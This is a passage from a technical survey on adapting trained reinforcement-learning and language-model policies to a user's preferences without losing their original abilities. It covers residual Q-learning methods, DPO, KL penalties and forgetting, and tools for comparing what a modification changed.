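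Two of the baselines infer the person's whole reward, one starting from the old policy's network and the other from a randomly initialised network. The table shows how many time steps the supervisor spent in control before their share of the time fell below 5%.

| Task and supervisor | *MEReQ* | *MEReQ* without credit for uninterrupted stretches | Whole reward, from the old network | Whole reward, from a random network |
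|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, simulated | 2,252 | 1,990 | 4,330 | 4,363 |
| Bottle, simulated | 2,342 | 3,338 | 2,976 | 5,298 |
| Highway, human | 654 | – | 1,270 | 2,482 |
| Bottle, human | 423 | – | 564 | 879 |

In the highway task, learning the difference roughly halved the supervision needed. The human figure of 654 steps is about 16 full drives of 40 steps each. In the bottle task, learning the difference took 21% less supervision than the stronger baseline with the simulated expert and 25% less with the human. However, the 95% confidence intervals overlap in the simulated bottle task, and the human results come from only three trials per method.

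Starting from the old network hardly helped the whole-reward method on the simulated highway. In the simulated bottle task, the supervision this method needed jumped after the first update, to as much as the version that started from a random network needed. Only the method that kept the reference policy in its objective retained the old skill.

Two further baselines imitate the person's corrections directly. On average, they also needed more supervision than *MEReQ*, and their results varied more between runs. In the bottle task, the simulated expert averaged a return of −116, the agent trained by *MEReQ* −141, and the better imitation baseline −158. This return combines the old task and the new preference. The paper gives no separate score for the old task, so it doesn't show directly how much of its original performance the agent kept.

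Part of *MEReQ*'s advantage may come from information supplied in advance. Its formula includes only the features on which the person and the agent disagree, so someone has to know beforehand which features those are. In the simulated tasks there was just one. The method also needs a simulator for every update, which keeps the supervisor waiting between rounds.

### Scoring old trajectories

A user can also judge recordings instead of supervising live. *Dynamic Policy Fusion for User Alignment Without Re-Interaction* (Palattuparambil, Karimpanal and Rana, 2024) reuses trajectories from the agent's original training. The user scores each of 2,000 trajectories on how well it matches their preference.

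A recurrent network, which reads a trajectory step by step, learns to predict the score. Its running prediction serves as a Q-function, Q′(s,a), for the user's preference. If the prediction rises from 2 to 3 when the car enters the preferred lane, that step gets a reward of 1. The method turns Q′ into a *preference policy* π_U with probabilities proportional to exp(Q′/T_U), where T_U is a temperature, and combines it with the original policy π:

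π̂(a|s) ∝ √(π(a|s) · π_U(a|s))

Hossain and colleagues later tested a formula that gives the same combination when c is 0.5. The square root ensures that combining two identical policies gives that same policy.

With a fixed T_U, the preference can overwhelm the task. An agent that should pass through a favourite spot on its way to a target may stay there for good. The method therefore recalculates T_U at every step:

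T_U = max(T_min, T_max / (1 + exp(−(g − η))))

Here η is a threshold, and g is the preference reward collected so far in the current run, minus the average preference reward over the available actions at each step. A higher T_U flattens the preference policy and so weakens it.

In the highway experiment, T_min was 0.3 and T_max was 5. Suppose η is 0 and Q′ is one point higher for one lane than for another. If the agent has neglected the preference and g is −3, T_U is 0.3 and the preference multiplies the odds of choosing the higher-valued lane by 5.3. The factor falls to 1.2 at g = 0 and 1.1 at g = 3, so the agent returns to its task once it has done enough of what the user likes.

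The square root made no difference in the experiments because the agents always took the most likely action, and a square root doesn't change which action that is. They effectively chose the action with the highest Q/T + Q′/T_U, where Q and T belong to the original policy. This sum combines separately learned values, so it has the weakness shown in the two-step example. The changing temperature limits how long the resulting error can do harm.

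| Environment | Measure | Original agent | Preference policy alone | Fixed T_U | Changing T_U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Visits to the preferred region in 20 steps | 0.09 | 6.55 | 3.79 | 1.46 |
| Navigation | Targets reached | 100% | 0.6% | 60% | 100% |
| Highway | Steps in the preferred lane, out of 50 | 10.9 | 31.8 | – | 29.9 |
| Highway | Task score | 40.3 | 28.5 | – | 39.3 |
| Pong | Time in the preferred paddle position | 8% | 90% | – | 56% |
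| Pong | Task score | 0.57 | 0.00 | – | 0.48 |

On the highway, the combined agent spent nearly as much time in the preferred lane as the preference policy alone and lost only 2% of the original score. In Pong, it lost about 16%. Palattuparambil and colleagues also trained a new agent on the stored data with both rewards weighted equally. This agent scored zero in Pong. In navigation, it reached the target 89% of the time when the user only wanted to avoid a region, but never when the user preferred one.

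The evidence for changing the temperature comes only from navigation, the only environment where a fixed temperature was also tested. Even there, the fixed temperature worked just as well when the user wanted to avoid a region, presumably because an agent can avoid a place without abandoning its route. The paper lists η as 0 for the highway results, but those results match its separate results for η = 2. In the separate results, the car spent 25.1 steps in the preferred lane and scored 40.0 at η = 0.

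The "user" in all these tests was a program that counted how often each trajectory met the preference. The researchers acknowledge that a real person scoring 2,000 recordings would tire and become inconsistent. Performance drops with fewer scores. The method also handles only discrete actions.

*MEReQ* and dynamic policy fusion suit people with access to different resources. *MEReQ* needs a simulator and a supervisor who watches new runs, but none of the old data. Dynamic policy fusion works without new runs, but it requires the trajectories from the agent's original training, which are rarely released with the policy. Recordings of the finished agent could only partly replace them, because training trajectories include clumsy early attempts and so are more likely to contain both good and bad examples of what the user cares about.

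### When the inferred preference is incomplete

An inferred reward can lead the agent to match the user on every measured feature and still make the agent worse. Suppose a car approaching a truck can stay in the left lane or follow the truck in the right lane, either closely or with a gap. The user gives 2 points for being in the right lane and subtracts 2 for following closely. The only feature in f is the lane, so the algorithm looks for the lane weight that reproduces the user's time in the right lane. All temperatures are 1.

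| | Right lane, close | Right lane, with a gap | Left lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| What the user wants | 12% | 45% | 43% |
| Agent with the inferred lane reward | 38% | 19% | 43% |

The new agent keeps right exactly as often as the user wants, 57% of the time. It also follows closely nearly twice as often as before, although the user wanted less of that. Because f does not include following distance, the agent keeps its old preference for following closely when it is in the right lane.

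More feedback of the same kind wouldn't help, because it wouldn't add the missing feature. A person watching the new agent might notice the problem and take over, even though the algorithm can't represent the reason.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* defines how informative interventions are by the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies that avoid them. If the gap is small, it matters little which of these policies the algorithm picks. If the gap is large, the algorithm needs another rule for choosing, and the paper proves that no rule is right for every possible true reward. Using log π to choose therefore assumes that the old policy was good at whatever the interventions didn't cover.

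### Counting the old behaviour twice

The opposite error occurs when the inferred reward includes what the agent already did. According to *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, the add-on reward that turns the reference policy π into the user's own policy π_E is

α·[log π_E(a|s) − log π(a|s)]

plus shaping terms. Leaving out the second logarithm gives a description of everything the user would do, and residual Q-learning then adds it to a policy that already does much of it.

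Take the delivery agent and a user who would like slightly more of route B.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| What the user wants | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Adding only the difference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Adding the user's whole preference | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Square root of the product | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Adding the whole preference makes route B less common than before. The user and the agent both prefer A, so adding the whole preference counts what they share twice, and this outweighs the change the user asked for. Even if the user wanted no change, A would rise to 91%.

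*MEReQ* avoids this because it compares the person with the customized agent, whose behaviour already reflects the old policy. If the two match from the start, θ stays at zero. The square root in dynamic policy fusion also protects a user who agrees with the agent, but it moves the agent only halfway towards what a user who disagrees wants. If the scores cover only the new wish, the square root halves the old policy's influence and, like a low fidelity weight, can make route C more common even though nobody asked for it.

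### Edits as feedback

Misra and colleagues compare three ways to interpret an edited draft. The edited text can serve as an example to imitate, as the preferred version in a comparison with the original draft, or as the basis for a penalty equal to the amount of editing.

Imitating the edited text comes close to double counting, because that text still contains every sentence the user left alone, whether they liked it or just didn't get to it. The edit cost is zero when the user changes nothing, so its negative can be added as a reward that covers only what was unsatisfactory. Misra and colleagues analysed reinforcement learning on this cost with a KL penalty, but found it hard to implement and didn't test it.

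They did test the effect of incomplete edits. Language models played *strong* users, who edited a text to meet all their preferences, and *weak* users, who edited it to meet a random selection of them. The table shows how much users later edited summaries, measured as changes per word of the response.

| Training | Edits from strong users | Edits from weak users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 |
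| Imitating the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Comparing draft and edit | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Imitation gained almost nothing with partial edits. Combining imitation with comparison worked best for summaries, but for emails, comparison alone did about as well with strong users and better with weak ones. These figures measure how well the models satisfied the user, not whether they kept their other abilities.

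### How much survives correction

A robot can learn from small physical corrections, which directly show how its actions should differ from those of the existing policy. In *FlowCorrect* (Welte, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a person used a virtual-reality controller to nudge a real robot arm while it ran a frozen policy. A small add-on network of about 10,000 parameters learned to reproduce the nudges where the person had made them and to leave the policy's actions unchanged elsewhere. A few successful runs without corrections served as examples of behaviour to preserve. Across four tabletop tasks, the arm succeeded in 80% of the cases it had previously failed, and the researchers report that it still performed as well on cases it could already handle.

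Other designs protect the old behaviour by limiting when or how the correction acts. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) uses corrections from 8 to 10 runs per task to train a gate that controls when to adjust a frozen policy, and to supply the possible directions of adjustment. The robot then refines its adjustments through practice with a reward. *Res-HIL* (2026) adds a correction network whose output starts at zero, so the robot is guaranteed to behave as before only until the first update.

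Real corrections are also messier than simulated ones. *Q-OIL* (2026) found that human interventions in robot manipulation were often suboptimal and could diverge from what the robot was learning. RIFT coped with simulated supervisors who stopped the agent late or at random, but a person who steers badly is a different problem. *Q-OIL* reduces the influence of corrections as they become rarer, so that the original task reward takes over again. A user who has only a released policy lacks that reward and would have to rely on log π instead.

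*Retention* directly measures how much of the original policy's ability survives further training. *Dream to Remember* (2026) defines it as the change in success, in percentage points, relative to the frozen original policy. The paper doesn't study human corrections, but its results show that large losses can go unnoticed if only the task being trained is measured. On five robot tasks, an existing training method called DiWA improved success at the task being trained, while retention fell by 36 to 53 points. With rehearsal added, the losses were 10 to 22 points, and the paper's own method had none.

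## What happens when the agent is a language model?

A language model is a policy too. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next *token* (a word or part of a word), and the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Adding the chosen token to the text produces the next state, and the process repeats until the model picks a token that ends the response.

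Several things are easier with a language model than with a robot. Nobody has to learn a dynamics model, a computer can sum exactly over all possible actions, and anyone who has the weights can compute log π for any text. Specifying the preference is the harder part. Few people could write a formula for a friendly tone, but most can say which of two answers is friendlier.

In standard training, the reference policy is the model just before preference training, usually after *supervised fine-tuning*, which teaches it to reproduce example responses. When someone customizes a released chatbot, the reference policy is the chatbot itself, which has already had preference training.

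### From comparisons to an implicit reward

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) first turns comparisons into a reward model. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response y₁ to response y₂ for a prompt x is

σ(r_R(x,y₁) − r_R(x,y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A lead of one point means that about 73% of judgements favour y₁. The developer fits r_R to the recorded comparisons, then trains the language model to maximise

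E[r_R(x,y)] − β·KL(π̂(·|x)‖π(·|x))

where E averages over prompts and over the model's own responses.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. If a whole response counts as one action, the closed-form optimum is π̂(y|x) = π(y|x)·exp(r_R(x,y)/β)/Z(x). Taking logarithms gives

r_R(x,y) = β log[π̂(y|x)/π(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

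Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards, so Z(x) cancels. DPO therefore replaces r_R with β log(π̂/π), the *implicit reward*, and adjusts the model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

The implicit reward is the counterpart of the add-on reward. It is positive for a response that has become more likely, negative for one that has become less likely, and zero for one whose probability hasn't changed.

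Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and 80% of users prefer the first. The reward difference that fits these judgements is log 4. At β = 1, the trained model should give the first answer four times as often as the second. At β = 0.1, the log-ratio is ten times as large, so the odds are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, and the model should almost never give the answer that 20% of users prefer.

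Datasets often contain only one judgement for each pair of responses. The loss for that pair then keeps falling as the gap between the responses widens, so the reference never pulls the model back.

The loss also depends only on the gap between the two answers. If both start at 10%, and training lowers the preferred one to 5% and the other to 1.25%, the preferred answer has gained the required four-to-one lead. But it is half as likely as before, and the lost probability has gone to responses that nobody compared.

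### Learning the residual Q-function from comparisons

*Q-Adapter* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies residual Q-learning to language models. As in the 2023 work on robots and simulated cars, the goal is to find the maximum-entropy policy for ωr + r_R. Here, however, the add-on reward r_R is unknown as well as the original reward r, and the user supplies only comparisons.

One could fit a reward model to the comparisons and then apply the residual update, but errors in the reward model would carry over into Q_R. *Q-Adapter* skips this step. For a fixed reference, each residual Q-function corresponds to exactly one add-on reward, which follows from rearranging the update:

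r_R(s,a) = Q_R(s,a) − γα̂ log Σ exp((Q_R(s′,a′) + ω′ log π(a′|s′))/α̂)

Here s′ is the text with token a attached, so there are no random outcomes to average over. Training repeats three steps:

1. The algorithm takes a recorded pair of responses and computes log π and the current Q_R at every token position.
2. It uses the formula to find the add-on reward that Q_R implies for each token, and adds up these rewards along each response.
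3. It adjusts Q_R to make the recorded preference more probable under the Bradley–Terry model. A penalty on the squared rewards stops them from growing without limit.

The model doesn't have to write any text during this training. (The first version of the paper prints the penalty with the wrong sign, and the later version corrects it.)

The adapter consists of small trainable matrices inside the layers of the frozen model, a technique called *LoRA*, plus an output layer that gives one number per token in the vocabulary. It has about 6 million trainable parameters, for a model of 8 billion. To choose a token, the system runs the network twice, once without the adapter for log π and once with it for Q_R, and samples from the usual residual Q-learning policy:

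π̂(a|s) ∝ exp((Q_R(s,a) + ω′ log π(a|s))/α̂)

The method is closer to DPO than it looks. Write V′(s) for α̂ times the logarithm of the sum in the reward formula, taken at state s. Solving the sampling formula for Q_R and substituting gives

r_R(s,a) = α̂ log π̂(a|s) − ω′ log π(a|s) + V′(s) − γV′(s′)

If γ is 1 and V′ is zero after the last token, the V′ terms along each response cancel, except for the one at the prompt. Both responses share that term, so it cancels when they are compared. If ω′ and α̂ also both equal β, the comparison term is exactly the DPO loss. The two methods can still differ in discounting, weights, the penalty on squared rewards and how the network represents the policy.

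Li, Zhang and colleagues stress the last of these. They argue that a KL constraint acts only on the training data, whereas *Q-Adapter* uses the intact reference on every prompt. The argument is reasonable, but using the reference everywhere doesn't guarantee fidelity. The adapter also produces numbers for prompts unlike any it trained on, and nothing in the loss keeps those numbers from changing the response.

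### New preferences and retained abilities

The July 2024 version of the paper tested Llama-3 8B on instruction data from four domains: academic, business, entertainment and literature. The comparison methods were supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, DPO, and RLHF with PPO, all with an adapter of similar size. The table gives average scores (%) on general tests across the four domains.

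| Test | Before | *Q-Adapter* | DPO | Supervised | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathQA (mathematics) | 40.7 | 40.5 | 38.6 | 38.2 | 39.1 |
| TinyGSM8K (word problems) | 46.8 | 50.3 | 42.7 | 38.9 | 36.9 |
| TinyMMLU (mixed knowledge) | 61.5 | 63.0 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 62.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.3 | 59.3 | 51.7 | 3.2 | 0.2 |

*Q-Adapter* kept the old abilities best. Its gains over the original model are probably not meaningful, since HumanEval has only 164 problems and the "tiny" tests use few questions. Programming scores collapsed after supervised fine-tuning, while general knowledge hardly changed. The models may therefore have stopped giving code in the form the test accepts, although the paper describes the collapse as a loss of coding ability. PPO started from the supervised model and may have inherited the problem.

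GPT-4-turbo judged how well each customized model's responses met the new preferences, compared with the original model's. Supervised fine-tuning did well, and *Q-Adapter* came close to it. DPO also beat the original model in every domain.

The second experiment is a harder test because the old and new preferences can conflict. The researchers first trained a model to be helpful, then customized it using comparisons about harmlessness. The win rates compare the customized model with the helpful one, so 50% would mean the two were equally good.

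| Measure (%) | Before | *Q-Adapter* | DPO | Supervised | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM8K | 23.6 | 21.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| TinyMMLU | 55.8 | 50.1 | 29.3 | 32.4 | 45.6 |
| Wins on helpfulness | – | 42.4 | 7.3 | 1.7 | 38.7 |
| Wins on harmlessness | – | 71.0 | 66.9 | 61.3 | 71.6 |

DPO and supervised fine-tuning removed most of the model's helpfulness, and *Q-Adapter* removed some of it. Compared with PPO, *Q-Adapter* was slightly more helpful, slightly less harmless, and clearly better on the general tests. Since *Q-Adapter* and DPO can share an objective, DPO's poor result comes more from its settings, or from changing the network directly, than from the aim of staying close to a reference.

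The fidelity weight had the expected effect. Of the four values tried, from 0.05 to 1, the highest gave the best helpfulness and the worst harmlessness, while the other three did well on harmlessness. The method assumes that the reference model was trained with RLHF, but Li, Zhang and colleagues note that many open models have had only supervised fine-tuning. The later version of the paper switches to Llama-3.1 and reports that forgetting under a KL-constrained method increased as training continued.

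### Changing the weight after training

A user who has both the reference and the customized model can change the balance without another training run, by mixing their token probabilities while generating text:

π_w(a|s) ∝ π(a|s)^(1−w) · π̂(a|s)^w

Setting w = 0 gives the reference model, and w = 1 gives the customized model. Suppose a reply can start with "Hello" or "Hi", and the user's training made "Hi" more common.

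| w | "Hello" | "Hi" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 (customized) | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 10% | 90% |

Each increase of 1 in w multiplies the odds of "Hi" by six. If the customized model is exactly optimal for a penalty weight of β, the mixture is exactly optimal for β/w on a single decision, so setting w to 0.5 has the same effect as doubling the penalty weight. Setting w above 1 magnifies both the intended effects of the training and its mistakes.

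Mixing token by token only approximates applying the formula to complete responses. Suppose the two models continue in the same way after "Hello", but after "Hi" the reference picks one continuation 99% of the time and the customized model picks another 99% of the time. At w = 0.5, applying the formula to complete responses gives those starting with "Hi" a total probability of 11%, because each of them is unlikely under one of the models. Mixing token by token starts with "Hi" 38% of the time, because it chooses the first token without accounting for what follows. Adding separately trained Q-functions goes wrong for the same reason.

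*Q-Adapter* allows a similar adjustment because ω′ appears in its sampling formula. But ω′ also appears in the equation used to train Q_R, so changing ω′ after training leaves Q_R slightly mismatched to the new value.

Other methods of this kind estimate a value to account for later tokens. *Transfer Q-star* estimates the value function for a new reward from a model that already follows another reward, and a setting controls how far the output departs from the reference model. *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* uses the original model to propose text and a separate module to reweight the proposals. Mixing two models requires running both for every token, and they must share a vocabulary.

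### Does the usual KL constraint prevent forgetting?

*BAPO* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) argues that a KL constraint, which is meant to keep a model close to its original policy, fails to preserve general knowledge and alignment when the model adapts to one person's taste. The researchers used DPO to train Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, on ten preferences: six about style, such as concise or unfriendly answers, and four about subject areas. Training made the rejected responses less likely, as intended, but it also made the model's own original responses to the same prompts less likely.

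Their remedy is an *anchor*. Before training, the reference answers every prompt, and the algorithm stores the answer y_b. It then adds to the DPO loss

5 · max(0, log[π(y_b|x)/π̂(y_b|x)])

This term is positive only when the original answer has become less likely. The table gives scores averaged over the six style preferences.

| Test | Before | DPO | DPO with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social reasoning | 72.0 | 69.7 | 71.6 |
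| Science questions | 79.8 | 78.5 | 81.0 |
| Humanities | 55.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |
| Social sciences | 62.7 | 65.7 | 66.1 |
| Honesty | 80.3 | 76.0 | 80.6 |
| Harmlessness | 89.7 | 87.9 | 87.9 |
| Ranks the user's preferred response higher | – | 93.2 | 97.8 |

The average losses under DPO are small, and the model improved on social sciences, so consistency is a better argument for the anchor. Some preferences did far more damage than others, and the standard deviation of the social-science score across the six styles fell from 8.4 points with DPO to 3.0 with the anchor. But in a second test on Gemma-2B, the anchor changed the knowledge and alignment scores by at most 0.3 points.

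The KL constraint in DPO covers only the tokens in the preferred and rejected responses, but in RLHF it applies to whatever the model writes. Lee and colleagues say it is limited to the preferred and rejected responses in both methods, which contradicts their own formula for the RLHF penalty. Their result is therefore evidence about DPO and methods like it.

### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

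Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They report that the KL divergence from the original model, measured on prompts from the *new* task, predicts how much the model forgets about other tasks. This would be useful because nobody can list all of a language model's old abilities, let alone test them.

In one experiment, researchers trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with different settings. Some versions used supervised fine-tuning. Others used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and without a KL penalty. The researchers measured forgetting by scores on six unrelated tests of common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. Among models with the same level of skill on the new task, those trained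 by reinforcement learning forgot much less. The same pattern appeared when a robot policy learned to pick up a can and was tested on opening and closing drawers.

To look for the cause, the researchers designed an experiment small enough to run to completion many times. They first trained a network to classify pictures of clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even label counts as correct for any even digit, so many different policies have perfect accuracy, and some can be much further from the original policy than others. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting on the clothing task each measure explained.

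| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL, old-from-new | 0.96 |
| KL, new-from-old | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Weights, scaled by their importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Weights, unscaled | 0.34 |

Shenfeld and colleagues measured the KL divergence without using the clothing pictures. When they plotted the results of both training methods against it, the points fell on one curve. The fit was weaker for the language models, with an R² of 0.71, which they attribute to noise in estimating both the divergence and the accuracy.

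A further test in the digit experiment comes closer to showing a cause. It used supervised fine-tuning on the correct labelling closest to the original network. The resulting network forgot even less than the ones trained by reinforcement learning, so forgetting seems to depend more on the policy that training arrives at than on the algorithm that produced it.

Reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original policy because it learns from the model's own responses. With a right-or-wrong reward, each update shifts probability towards correct answers that the model already gives. The paper proves that, in a simplified setting, this process converges to the always-correct policy with the lowest new-from-old divergence. Supervised examples can come from any source, so they can pull the model towards a way of writing that it would rarely have produced.

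*BAPO* and *RL's Razor* largely agree once we account for which responses each study uses. The best predictor of forgetting in *RL's Razor* is the old-from-new divergence, which averages log(π/π̂) over the original model's responses. The anchor in *BAPO* penalises the same log ratio for one stored response per prompt, with negative values set to zero. DPO doesn't directly limit the divergence, because its loss contains only the two responses that people compared. The forgetting that DPO allows is therefore not evidence against the predictor.

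### Later tests of the prediction

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found mixed support for the prediction when teaching Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B new facts. It measured KL per token on the training data and forgetting on mathematics and instruction following. The correlation was moderate and positive on one dataset but often negative on another, of biomedical questions, where models with higher KL sometimes forgot less. Each correlation is based on only six models, so even a correlation of 0.8 could be due to chance.

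*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also finds that KL between outputs doesn't fully predict forgetting. It uses the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as *RL's Razor* and measures how much fine-tuning degrades individual attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between positions in the text. With supervised fine-tuning, the model learned science questions faster, but more of its attention heads degraded. This may help explain why changing a model's behavior on new prompts disturbs its old skills, a question Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge they can't answer.

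The pattern did hold for preference training in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), where safety and helpfulness scores both fell as the divergence from the earlier model grew. Most fine-tuning runs stayed within 0.3 nats per token, but even that small divergence adds up to 60 nats over a 200-token response.

Divergence on new-task prompts probably predicts forgetting best when the new task has many solutions and training could lead the model to any of them. With a personal preference, the user wants the behaviour itself to change. If a user wants every cooking question answered in French, the model will diverge a lot on cooking questions, but its algebra need not change. Measuring the divergence on algebra problems, or simply testing the model on them, would show whether it had.

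Developers can also apply the penalty to text outside the new task. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) fine-tunes models on a small set of artificial sentences, and at every update penalises the KL divergence on 100 sentences from Wikipedia and a collection of books. The model can then change freely on the new material while the penalty protects its handling of ordinary text. Abilities that the 100 sentences don't exercise get little protection.

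### Is the penalty still needed?

A KL penalty may add little if reinforcement learning already stays close to the original model. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then tested them on the other tasks, mathematics and two sets of safety prompts. The balance between learning and forgetting was similar with a penalty weight of 0.05 and with no penalty, except for Llama on instruction following.

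They too attribute the low forgetting to learning from the model's own responses, and illustrate this with bell curves. When a single curve represents the whole model, reinforcement learning forgets slightly more than supervised fine-tuning, because the curve has to leave the old task to reach the new one. With separate curves for the old and new tasks, reinforcement learning moves the new curve and barely changes the old one, while supervised fine-tuning takes probability away from the old one.

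This suggests a way to limit forgetting with less compute. Supervised fine-tuning on the original model's correct answers still caused considerable forgetting, but Chen and colleagues reduced it substantially by having the model write new answers before each pass through the data.

In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, an explicit penalty reduces forgetting much more. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found severe forgetting with standard LoRA training. A KL weight of 0.01 almost eliminated it but slowed learning somewhat. With a weight of 0.001, the model learned slightly better than with no penalty, but a significant part of the forgetting returned. The best results came from combining the penalty with rehearsal on a substitute for the original training data.

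The argument for dropping the KL penalty from reinforcement learning comes from tasks where answers can be checked reliably. A reward based on such a check has an upper limit, so the heavy-tailed rewards that can make a KL penalty fail don't arise, and the model gains little by producing strange text. Training for a user's preferences usually relies on a learned reward, which is much easier to exploit. The 2025 study of pessimistic reward models found that training on an ordinary reward model without the penalty made the responses much worse. The penalty is therefore still worth using for this kind of customization, even if the model would have kept its general knowledge without it.

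## How can a person see what a modification changed?

After a modification, a user may be given a distance from the old policy and a total score, but neither figure shows which behaviours changed. In the earlier example with two equivalent buttons, KL divergence was far larger for the harmless swap than for the change that ruined half the journeys.

Total scores can be just as uninformative. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, trained a simulated car on a busy four-lane highway, with rewards for speed and keeping right and a penalty for collisions. Over the first four million steps, its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.85. Then it learned to drive faster and crashed more often, but the extra reward for speed made up for the crashes, so someone watching only the total reward would have missed the change.

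An agent's working style can also change as its reward rises. In one training run in *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), a language-model agent's reward rose from about 0.54 to 0.73, while it wrote 42% fewer thinking tokens and its self-correction phrases fell from 19.7 to 8.0 per task. In a second run, which differed only in its training tasks, thinking tokens and self-correction phrases both increased.

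### Measuring one behaviour at a time

Rachum and colleagues define a *behaviour measure* as any function that turns a policy into a single number. For tailgating, they suggest averaging

1 − π(slower|o)

over a fixed set of observations o in which the car is close behind another. If the old policy slows down with an average probability of 0.9 in these situations and the new one with 0.6, the measure rises from 0.1 to 0.4. This requires only action probabilities and no new runs. Both policies face the same situations, so differences in traffic can't distort the comparison.

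The choice of situations can distort the measure, though. A measure based on overtaking from 20 metres is misleadingly low for a policy that overtakes from 10 metres. A policy may also have arbitrary probabilities in situations it never reaches, and a measure that includes those situations could show a change that nobody would see on the road.

Scoring the old task and the new preference separately can show what a modification changed. For the customized Ant robot, separate scores showed losses on the original task that the total score hid. *TalkToAgent* (2025) goes further by splitting the reward into components. A user can propose an alternative policy, such as a simple on-off controller, and compare the two policies' expected results on each component.

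### Finding where two policies disagree

A user has to suspect a change before choosing a measure for it. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, instead search for states where two agents choose different actions. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. One agent acts in the simulator, and at each step the algorithm checks what the other agent would do.
2. When they disagree, each agent continues separately from that state for a few steps.
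3. The algorithm values the two resulting states by adding both agents' estimates, after putting them on a common scale. The larger the difference between these values, the more important the disagreement.
4. The agents swap roles, and the user sees the most important disagreements as short videos with both agents on screen.

The third step deals with the equivalent buttons. If both actions lead to the same state, the difference is zero, however often the agents disagree.

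In one test, 74 people watched pairs of agents play the video game Frogger and picked the better player. For all three pairs, people who saw videos of the agents disagreeing chose correctly more often than those who saw a separate summary of each agent's most important moments. In a second test, 45 people judged which of two highway-driving agents had a particular trait, such as keeping its distance. Disagreement videos had a clear advantage in only one comparison, and Amitai and Amir attribute most of that advantage to an unlucky selection of clips in the separate summaries.

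The number of disagreements is a poor measure of how much two agents' aims differ. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, separate differences in preference from differences in ability. They attribute a disagreement to preference if both agents are confident in their choices, value the current state similarly, and place about equal value on where they each end up ten steps later. They tested the method on merging into a lane beside another car, with 1,000 runs per comparison.

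| Agents compared | Disagreements | Disagreements of preference |
|---|---|---|
| Same reward, both fully trained | 1,843 to 2,910 | 0 |
| Same reward, one barely trained | 2,001 to 3,000 | 0 |
| Cautious agent and one with a progress weight of 1 | 1,490 | 0 |
| Cautious agent and one with a progress weight of 2 | 2,779 | 182 |
| Cautious agent and one with a progress weight of 3 | 2,464 | 216 |
| Cautious agent and one with a progress weight of 4 | 2,756 | 927 |

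The filtered counts match what the cars did. With a progress weight of 1, the agent merged behind the other car, as the cautious agent did, and with higher weights it merged in front. Retraining an agent on an unchanged reward can therefore produce thousands of disagreements without any change in its aims. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) approximates policies with logical rules and measures their differences action by action. It similarly found that two agents on the same team differed nearly as much as opponents did, probably because the teammates had divided the work.

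Video summaries and the preference filter both need the agents' Q-values, which a released policy may not include. For a maximum-entropy policy at temperature 1, the filter's confidence score can still be computed, because it equals the probability of the most likely action. But action probabilities don't show how highly an agent values a state. A user could instead run both policies from each state where they disagree and compare the add-on reward they earn, along with any available measure of performance on the original task.

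### Can people tell whether their feedback helped?

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested how well people judge a modification that resulted from their own feedback. The agent moved on a grid, where it had to collect coloured balls, avoid lava and reach a goal within 70 steps. Participants knew the scoring: 4 points for a blue ball, 2 for a green one, −2 for a red one, −3 for entering lava and −0.1 per step.

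After a tutorial, a quiz and three practice games, each participant went through five rounds. They watched the agent play and marked the actions they would have chosen differently. The system then picked a new policy from a set of six, trained in advance with different preferences, according to how well it agreed with the participant's corrections so far. It told participants that updates could make the agent better or worse. What happened next depended on the group:

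- The *notice* group read that the agent had been updated and had no choice about accepting the new policy.
- The *same-board* group saw the old and new policies side by side on the board where they had given feedback.
- The *random-board* group saw them on a board drawn at random from 18.
- The *contrast* group saw them on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

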